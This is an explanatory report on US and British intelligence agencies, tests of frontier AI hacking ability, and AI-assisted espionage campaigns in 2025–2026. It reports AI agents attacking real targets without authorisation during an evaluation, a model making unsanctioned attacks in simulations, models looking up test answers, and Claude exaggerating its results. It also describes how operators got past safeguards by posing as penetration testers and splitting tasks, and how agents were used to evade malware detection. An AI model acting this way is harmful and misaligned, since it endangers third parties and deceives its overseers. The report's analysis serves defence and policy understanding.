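# Intelligence agencies, AI for cyber operations, and the treatment of frontier AI as a weapon

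## Agencies, cyber operations and the meaning of securitisation

Intelligence agencies gather information that other governments, armed groups and criminals want to keep secret. Much of it is now stored on computers, and one way to get it is to exploit a flaw in their software. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now find such flaws quickly, so agencies want to use them and governments worry about who else will use them.

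In 2026 the US government ordered secret tests of the strongest AI models and gave its director of national intelligence the job of coordinating federal work on AI. For eighteen days in June it also placed two models under export control, which requires government permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad. Some politicians and researchers now compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Observers disagree about why intelligence agencies are adopting AI so fast, what goes wrong when a government treats a computer program as a weapon, and whether doing so makes international agreement on AI easier or harder.

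### The agencies

A signals intelligence agency gathers intelligence from communications and electronic systems. The American one is the National Security Agency (NSA). *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), its director's report to a Senate committee, describes it as a support agency for the armed forces, a member of the intelligence community and the security overseer for vital national security systems. Its spying and security roles can conflict. When its staff find a vulnerability (a flaw that weakens a system's security), they can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the software's maker, who will then repair it.

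US Cyber Command belongs to the armed forces. The Pentagon set it up in 2010 to defend the country against hostile hackers, to run and protect the military's own networks, and to carry out cyber operations for commanders in the field. Its purposes differ from the NSA's even when the two have the same target. An NSA team inside a foreign ministry's server wants to keep reading what is there, for years if possible, while a Cyber Command team may want the server to fail on a particular day.

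General Joshua Rudd has led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command since 20 March 2026, according to his official NSA biography, *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. The arrangement is known in Washington as the "dual hat". Rudd defends it on grounds of speed, and had already argued for it before taking the job, in written testimony summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026). The Trump administration had intended to separate the two organisations but gave up because the task was too complex, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*.

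The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian body inside the Department of Homeland Security and does no spying. It issues binding orders on the security of civilian federal computers. It also provides tools and services to states, local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a June 2026 order directed CISA to expand this work.

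An AI testing institute measures what models can do. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI, though some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The office is the same under all three names, and most of its work so far carries the name CAISI.

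CAISI sits within NIST, the Commerce Department's institute for measurement and standards. It reaches voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also works with the intelligence agencies on testing methods. Its published tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing US dominance of international standards, so it is not a neutral laboratory.

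Britain has a counterpart for each.

| Role | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | NSA | GCHQ |
| Offensive cyber operations | US Cyber Command | National Cyber Force |
| Civilian cyber defence | CISA | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| Testing AI models | CAISI | AI Security Institute |

The British and American agencies match only loosely. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, as the foreword to *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (2021) notes, so Britain's civilian defenders work for its signals intelligence agency, whereas CISA is independent of the NSA. The National Cyber Force, which dates from 2020, is only partly military. It puts staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the foreign intelligence service (SIS, or MI6) under one command, and plans for roughly equal numbers from the defence and intelligence sides, according to its *Responsible Cyber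 Power in Practice* (2023). The testing institutes are the closest pair, and NIST lists joint work by the two, including a test of a model before its release.

### What happens in an offensive cyber operation

An offensive cyber operation means entering, spying on, disrupting or damaging another party's computer systems without permission. Operators first look for a way in, often a vulnerability, and then need an exploit, a working method of using that flaw. Once inside, they try to stay unnoticed while they learn how the network is laid out and work towards the machines they want to reach, which can take a long time. Rudd accuses Chinese operators of embedding themselves in American infrastructure so that they are in position if a crisis comes.

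Defenders can find it very hard to tell espionage from preparation for sabotage because the access looks the same until the last stage, when the intruders either copy data or interfere with the system. The National Cyber Force finds that it often achieves more by making an adversary's systems unreliable over time than by shutting them down, since the adversary may quickly replace a system that has stopped working. A group that no longer trusts its own data may stay hesitant long after the fault has gone.

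Some of this work is much harder to staff than the rest. Finding previously unknown flaws and building reliable exploits takes specialists whom private firms also want to hire. Moving through an unfamiliar network undetected also takes experience. Sorting the stolen material is laborious, but more people can do it, and software has long done some of it.

The agencies' own accounts are consistent with this scarcity, though they describe it in general terms. Rudd told the senators that Cyber Command's forces meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment", and that the Pentagon did not foresee in 2012 how many people sustained operations would need. The National Cyber Force builds capabilities in reusable blocks because it often has no time to make a tool from scratch for each target. The NSA was recruiting again in the autumn of 2026, after being unsettled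 by the first months of the Trump presidency, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026).

A shortage of skilled people gives an agency a strong motive to try AI, but it is not evidence that AI fills the gap. Rudd lists uses for AI in nearly every part of the work, from collection and detection to exploitation and command. Rudd also reports success in a growing number of pilot projects but does not name any of them.

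### Securitisation, and two meanings of "classify"

Governments have some freedom to treat a program that finds software flaws as a commercial product, a repair tool or a weapon. Securitisation is the political process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The term applies whether or not the threat is real, and leaders can securitise a small danger while leaving a large one to ordinary politics.

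Officials use the word "classify" for two different acts. Secrecy classification restricts information to people with official clearance, so it is an offence to show an ambassador's report stamped "secret" to someone without it. Weapon classification treats a model or capability, in law or policy, as an arms-like item that people need permission to possess or transfer. For example, an American hunter can buy a military-grade night-vision scope and read the whole manual, but will generally need a licence to send the scope abroad.

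Both ideas appear in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a secret testing process to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities pass the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service compares this new category to dual-use goods, such as lasers and aircraft electronics, that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, agree to control. But the order does not go as far as classifying models as weapons, because companies join the scheme voluntarily and need no licence to release a model.

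The June export-control directive went further on that side and involved no secrecy about the product. DW reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, and its sister model Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model.

### The main events of 2026

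- 20 March: Rudd becomes head of both the NSA and Cyber Command.
- May: CAISI agrees with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which developers can volunteer to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it.
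- 5 June: In a national security memorandum, Trump tells the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.
- 12 to 30 June: The export-control directive is in force. Anthropic switches both models off for all customers, and the Commerce Department then lifts the controls, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).
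- 3 August: An official says that the voluntary testing framework under the June order is final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).
- 13 September: Reporters reveal a plan to restructure the NSA, with a centre devoted to AI.
- 4 October: Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force, as ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026) relates.

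### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Much of what the public knows about the agencies comes from anonymous officials. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) relied on several anonymous sources, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment. A day later, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described an overhaul with five centres. The agreement makes the outline more credible, but both reporters may have spoken to the same few people.

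Some of the reporting is second-hand. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. The decision to keep the dual hat may never have been put in writing. The Record's three unnamed sources said that senior officials had simply accepted it, apparently without a presidential memo. Such sources may know exactly what happened, but they may also be competing with another office for money or authority, and outsiders have no way to find out whether they are.

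AI companies are the other main source, and they have products to sell and regulators to answer. The public learned the government's reasons for the June directive largely from Anthropic, which received it. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the concern was a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards, called the problem narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's account may be accurate, but the company was hoping to sell shares to the public later in the year, and DW called the order a potentially major setback to that plan. The directive itself is better established than the reasons for it, because a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos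 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) noted.

Official documents have the advantage of named authors and dates, but those authors have interests of their own. Rudd was addressing a committee that helps to decide Cyber Command's powers and money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, promotes the policy as much as it describes it. RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'* observed that the British force explained its operating principles in public for the first time in 2023. However, the force generally does not acknowledge individual operations, so outsiders cannot check its claims of success against particular cases.

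Other documents have not been made public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the testing framework was ready in August, the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

Tests of models produce the most exact results, but a test network is usually simpler and less well defended than a real one. Access to the results is also a problem. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator's letter to two White House officials, raised reports in June that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. CAISI has published since then, and NIST's list of its work includes an item on a Chinese model that came out in August. Secret testing of American models is harder to judge from outside, and the Federation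 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

Reports of real operations avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but investigators can describe only the intruders they catch. The investigator is often the company whose model the intruders used, or a firm that sells protection against such intrusions. The June directive is valuable as a real case of export control on a model, but it is only one case and lasted less than three weeks.

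The remaining evidence is further from the agencies' daily work. The outcomes of historical precedents, such as earlier controls on knowledge and code, are known, but a writer can choose the precedent that suits the argument. Strategic theory relies on assumptions about how rival states would behave, which no crisis over advanced AI has yet seriously tested. Studies of political language can trace when leaders began to speak of AI as a threat, but can less easily show that the speeches changed policy. The diplomatic record shows what governments were willing to sign, but it is a poor guide to what they would have signed if they had never come to see AI as a security matter.

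## Tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations

Intelligence agencies are short of people who can find flaws, build exploits and move through a network unnoticed. Tests of AI models measure how much of that work the models can already do. Testers give models isolated security puzzles, let them attack a simulated network from start to finish, or have them search real software for unknown flaws. They can also compare people working with an AI model to people working without one.

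Most of the public results from 2026 come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI in the United States, and the companies that make the models. The NSA has a key role in the US government's testing programme, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), but those tests are secret.

Two models sharply raised expectations of AI's cyber abilities in the spring. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks.

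### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a short piece of text, the "flag", on a system with a deliberate weakness, which the model has to find and exploit to read the text. Scoring is easy because the model either submits the right text or it doesn't. AISI's collection has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

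Every leading model has solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so only the harder levels still separate them. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error and smaller than the gap between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview.

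AI models can save a lot of time on some tasks. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to finish a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reported.

AISI also converts puzzle scores into human working time. Its staff estimate how long an expert would need for each task, and they have timed real people on over a third of the tasks. They then work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Results from METR, a non-profit research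 group that runs similar tests on general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend, but AISI cannot say how much better, because they can solve almost every task in the test. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate how long a task the models can complete. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a Stanford warning that tests intended to last for years "are saturated in months".

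A model can also score well without hacking. CAISI read records of models working on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Real intruders look things up too, but they would not find a published solution for breaking into a foreign ministry's server.

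### Attacks on a whole network

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's main range is "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

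The table shows how quickly results changed. The July figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on a joint test of a Chinese model. It gives combined results for the strongest American models.

| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
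| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| Strongest American models | July | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | July | 11 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for one that succeeds in 6. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 3 of 10 in the next. The table is therefore poor evidence for ranking models with similar scores. The overall rise is much harder to attribute to chance, because the average number of steps also rose.

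A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems. No model had completed it when AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests a model only once, before its release, may therefore underestimate what the company has a few weeks later.

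An attempt by a model costs little compared with an expert's time. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a page on a personal wiki that summarises AISI's work, puts the cost of an attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at about £65. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when the strongest models were still improving. An intelligence agency could afford much longer runs.

Chinese developers are not far behind. In the summer AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

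Agencies also need a model that attacks only what its operators tell it to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents targeted real people and organisations during a routine evaluation in late July. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, none of them successful. AISI later traced a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services the target relies on) in that incident to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This result does not measure how good the model is at hacking.

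### Why small gains in reliability matter

A small improvement in the reliability of each step can make a long operation much more likely to succeed. If an operation has ten independent steps, all of which must work, and each works 90% of the time, the whole operation succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each step works 98% of the time, the operation succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

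Longer operations are even more sensitive to the reliability of each step. Over 32 steps, 90% reliability gives a success rate of only 3%, while 98% gives 52%. For "The Last Ones", completing 3 attempts in 10 corresponds to about 96.3% reliability at each step, and completing 6 in 10 corresponds to about 98.4%. On this simple model, Mythos Preview needed to improve by only about two percentage points per step to double its rate of complete attacks.

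In practice, the steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty. A password stolen early may make several later steps easy, while a mistake about the network's layout can spoil everything that follows. A model may also get stuck repeatedly in the same place, as the first version of Mythos Preview did in "Cooling Tower", where it could not get past the ordinary office computers to reach the industrial equipment.

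AISI's April figures suggest the same thing. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps overall, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. If all the steps had been independent and equally hard, the failures would have averaged about 12. Seven failures are too few to rule out chance, but the numbers fit a network with some easy stretches and a few hard steps later.

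Success also depends on whether the model can try again. A step that works 90% of the time works 99% of the time with one independent second try, and ten such steps all succeed about 90% of the time. A second try on a test range only uses more tokens, but a failed try on a real network may alert somebody. If each step also carried a 5% risk of discovery, and discovery ended the operation, the chance of completing all ten steps would fall from about 90% to about 54%.

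### Searches for flaws in real software

Puzzles and ranges contain planted flaws. Real software is a harder test because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6 found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" and, unlike earlier models, could also write the exploits. The company also reported bugs in every major operating system. These figures come from the company that sells the models, and a raw count does not measure how many of the flaws would be useful to an intruder.

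ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the separate skill of writing exploits. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. The flaws were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

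The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government tried the models on its own software. Teams from nine government organisations spent a month using them to look for flaws in code the government had already published. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some of the flaws were critical, including one that would have let outsiders run their own code in a system supporting a key digital service. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

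The £32 excludes the cost of staff, who could not check possible flaws nearly as fast as the models reported them. Some of the findings were problems that the departments already knew about and had contained. The Coordination Centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code if people divide up the work well. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar point in a June letter to the Trump administration, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

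Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a trial copy of AISI's own research platform, in a cloud environment with defences. They wanted to learn what a model can do in a defended system, which the ranges do not show. AISI reported that the staff fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

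### People with and without AI

An agency thinking of buying AI for its staff would most like to know how much it improves their work. The best way to find out is to give two similar groups the same tasks, let only one group use a model, and compare the results. Such a trial can also show whether AI helps beginners more than experts, which matters to an agency that cannot recruit enough experts.

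Published trials of this kind are scarce. AISI's list of its work up to late October 2026 includes a pilot study of AI and productivity in common workplace tasks, but no trial on hacking. One likely reason is that developers often give AISI only a short time with a new model before its release, and recruiting and training two groups of skilled people would take much longer. The institute chose automated tests partly because of this time limit, as one of its researchers explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

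The other tests are a poor substitute. Every team in the British government's exercise had AI, so nobody knows how many of the 407 findings they would have made without it. AISI's timings compare a person working alone with a model working alone, but an agency would normally have the two work together.

### Two results in codebreaking

Codebreaking is central to signals intelligence. Two results from 2026 bear directly on it, and people and AI worked together on both.

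HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. A digital signature proves who sent a message or made a piece of software, so someone who can forge one can pass off a harmful program as a genuine update. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

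Halving the key strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half, because strength is measured in bits and each extra bit doubles the work. If a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴, which is about eighteen billion billion times fewer. But nobody had put HAWK into use yet, so the discovery gave no one access to real secrets.

RSA is one of the oldest and most widely used methods of encryption and digital signature, and its security relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with guidance from human experts, had needed only weeks to find two weaknesses in the old 1024-bit version, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. One involves getting past older protections on digital signatures, and the other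 involves factoring many keys in bulk.

Security experts have recommended longer keys for years, so most up-to-date systems should be safe from both. A signals intelligence agency still has good reasons to care about old keys, because some equipment stays in service for decades and the agency may have kept intercepted messages that it could not decrypt at the time.

Neither announcement gives a success rate. Companies have more reason to publicise a broken code than a month of failed attempts, and an agency would need to know about both before deciding how many cryptographers to replace.

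### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have nobody watching the network and no software to detect intruders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route to the end exists, which a real attacker cannot count on. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. It is now building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

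Stealth matters even more in espionage than in sabotage, but a model can get a full score on a cyber range by taking over the network in an afternoon, even if its activity is easy to detect. A test of espionage would have to measure how long a model can remain undetected, and none of the tests described above does that.

Failure also has much worse consequences in a real operation than in a laboratory test. Defenders who catch an intruder can study the exploit and have the flaw repaired, which may stop the exploit from working against every other target too. The victim may also work out which country was responsible. An agency might prefer a method that works half the time and leaves no trace to one that works 90% of the time but exposes the agency when it fails.

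AISI accepts that its tests also make models look weaker than they are, because it limits the number of tokens and uses simple supporting software. A range can therefore overstate how well a model would do against a well-defended bank while understating what a well-funded agency could do with it.

### The NSA's exercise with Mythos

The NSA has tried a Mythos model on real government networks. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He cited General Rudd as his source and was arguing for compulsory tests of new models before release.

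The Economist quoted Warner's remark accurately, but people on social media soon turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and on "very particular conditions", and regretted not having said so.

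On 23 June a US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together, under a company programme for securing important software. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that this account comes from a single unnamed official.

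The public has Senator Warner's account of what a general said, and an anonymous official who disputes its most important point. Both may be describing the same events. Suppose the NSA tested 20 systems, gave the model an ordinary employee's login and a plan of each network, and the model found a serious flaw in 18 of the systems in one afternoon. A senator might sum that up as breaking into almost all of them. But Warner's words would also fit a model that started with no login or network plan, got past alert defenders and took full control of 18 systems. The second result would be much stronger evidence of an agency's chances against a foreign government.

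AISI publishes the starting point, the number of steps and attempts, and the token limit, and it states that no defenders were present, so readers can tell such cases apart. The NSA has published none of this. It is also unclear how much of the work people did and whether the flaws were new. Earlier reports said the NSA was impressed by how quickly Mythos found vulnerabilities, including in trials on Microsoft products. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* observed that the officials behind those reports did not say what the flaws were or whether the agency already knew about them.

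Weaknesses in the networks may explain part of the result. In September Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defences, said decades of delayed maintenance had left its networks in "potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). If the classified systems had similar problems, a less capable model might have done nearly as well.

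Skilled people might have done so too. In Eligible Receiver, a secret 1997 exercise, NSA staff played Iranian, North Korean and Cuban hackers against defenders from seven parts of the US government. The defenders failed to stop them from causing major simulated damage to power grids and emergency call centres, as BRG's *Nervous System* recounts. If a human team could still get into most of the government's systems today, Mythos mainly adds speed and leaves less need for skilled labour. An agency with too few experts would value both, but nobody outside the NSA can tell how large the gain was without a human team's results on the same systems.

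## AI observed in real cyber operations

Real intruders face organisations that may be watching for them. By September 2025, at least one group was leaving most of the work to AI. AI companies and security firms have since described several such operations in detail. There is much less evidence about American agencies' own use of AI for attack.

### A Chinese campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs. The company banned the accounts and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a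 handful of cases.

The operators built a program that split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked innocent by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. People chose the targets and approved the important steps: the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of what to copy.

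Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The operator supplied about 4% of the working time, but that share doesn't measure how much skill people contributed, since experienced people had designed the program that directed Claude. Nobody knows how the group would have done without AI.

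Claude exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group's operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on free, standard security tools and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's account for its lack of evidence. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that others could have used to look for the same intruders. It also did not explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. Its account ended by urging security teams to use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI. These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% figure as a company's estimate, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign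 happened, especially since other investigators have later described similar operations.

### Russian and Chinese operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. This time, the company also published technical traces for several of them. One operation was run by Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts.

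The spies also automated part of the work of staying hidden. AI agents checked whether security products had recognised the group's malicious programs and, if so, altered and rebuilt them until the products no longer recognised them. Defenders used to gain some time with each new detection, because the intruders needed people to rewrite their tools. This is some of the best public evidence that AI helps with stealth, which the laboratory tests leave out. However, evading a security product is easier than evading an alert human defender.

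A second group, of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude to search for new flaws around the clock. Agents took apart the software of security appliances, suggested where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy in the group's own laboratory, then revised it and tried again if it failed. One search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The link to a government is less clear than in the Russian case. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the group collected matched a state's interests, but the operators did their hands-on work against victims inside China.

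Both groups used Anthropic's ordinary models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on the Mythos or Fable models, which it attributes partly to their safeguards, though restricted access may also explain it. The intrusions it describes show what spies can do with models weaker than those with the best laboratory results.

In September, Google's threat analysts also found that criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks (Townsend 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Two months later, Google described an intrusion in the American aerospace sector that involved an AI hacking tool (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). It also found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters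 and spread through networks.

### ARTEX

An American AI company can ban customers who misuse its models, but it can't stop them from using other models. ARTEX is an open-source program that directs AI agents through an intrusion, using whatever model its user connects to it. A Chinese security engineer released it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for testing defences, and attackers were using it by August. In the cases the FBI has analysed, they mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which are cheap and capable and apparently help anyone who describes the attack as a test. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported these findings in November.

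The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of them belong to researchers and companies testing themselves.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The security firm CrowdStrike, which described the campaign, calls the group Vapor Panda. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of the organisations, fewer than 5%, and continued working inside them. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about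 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for a run on its test network.

People still contributed a lot. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the victim's mail server containing keys that nobody had replaced. The agent used them to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, and connection settings from a user's sent mail. A model without stolen files would have had a much harder task.

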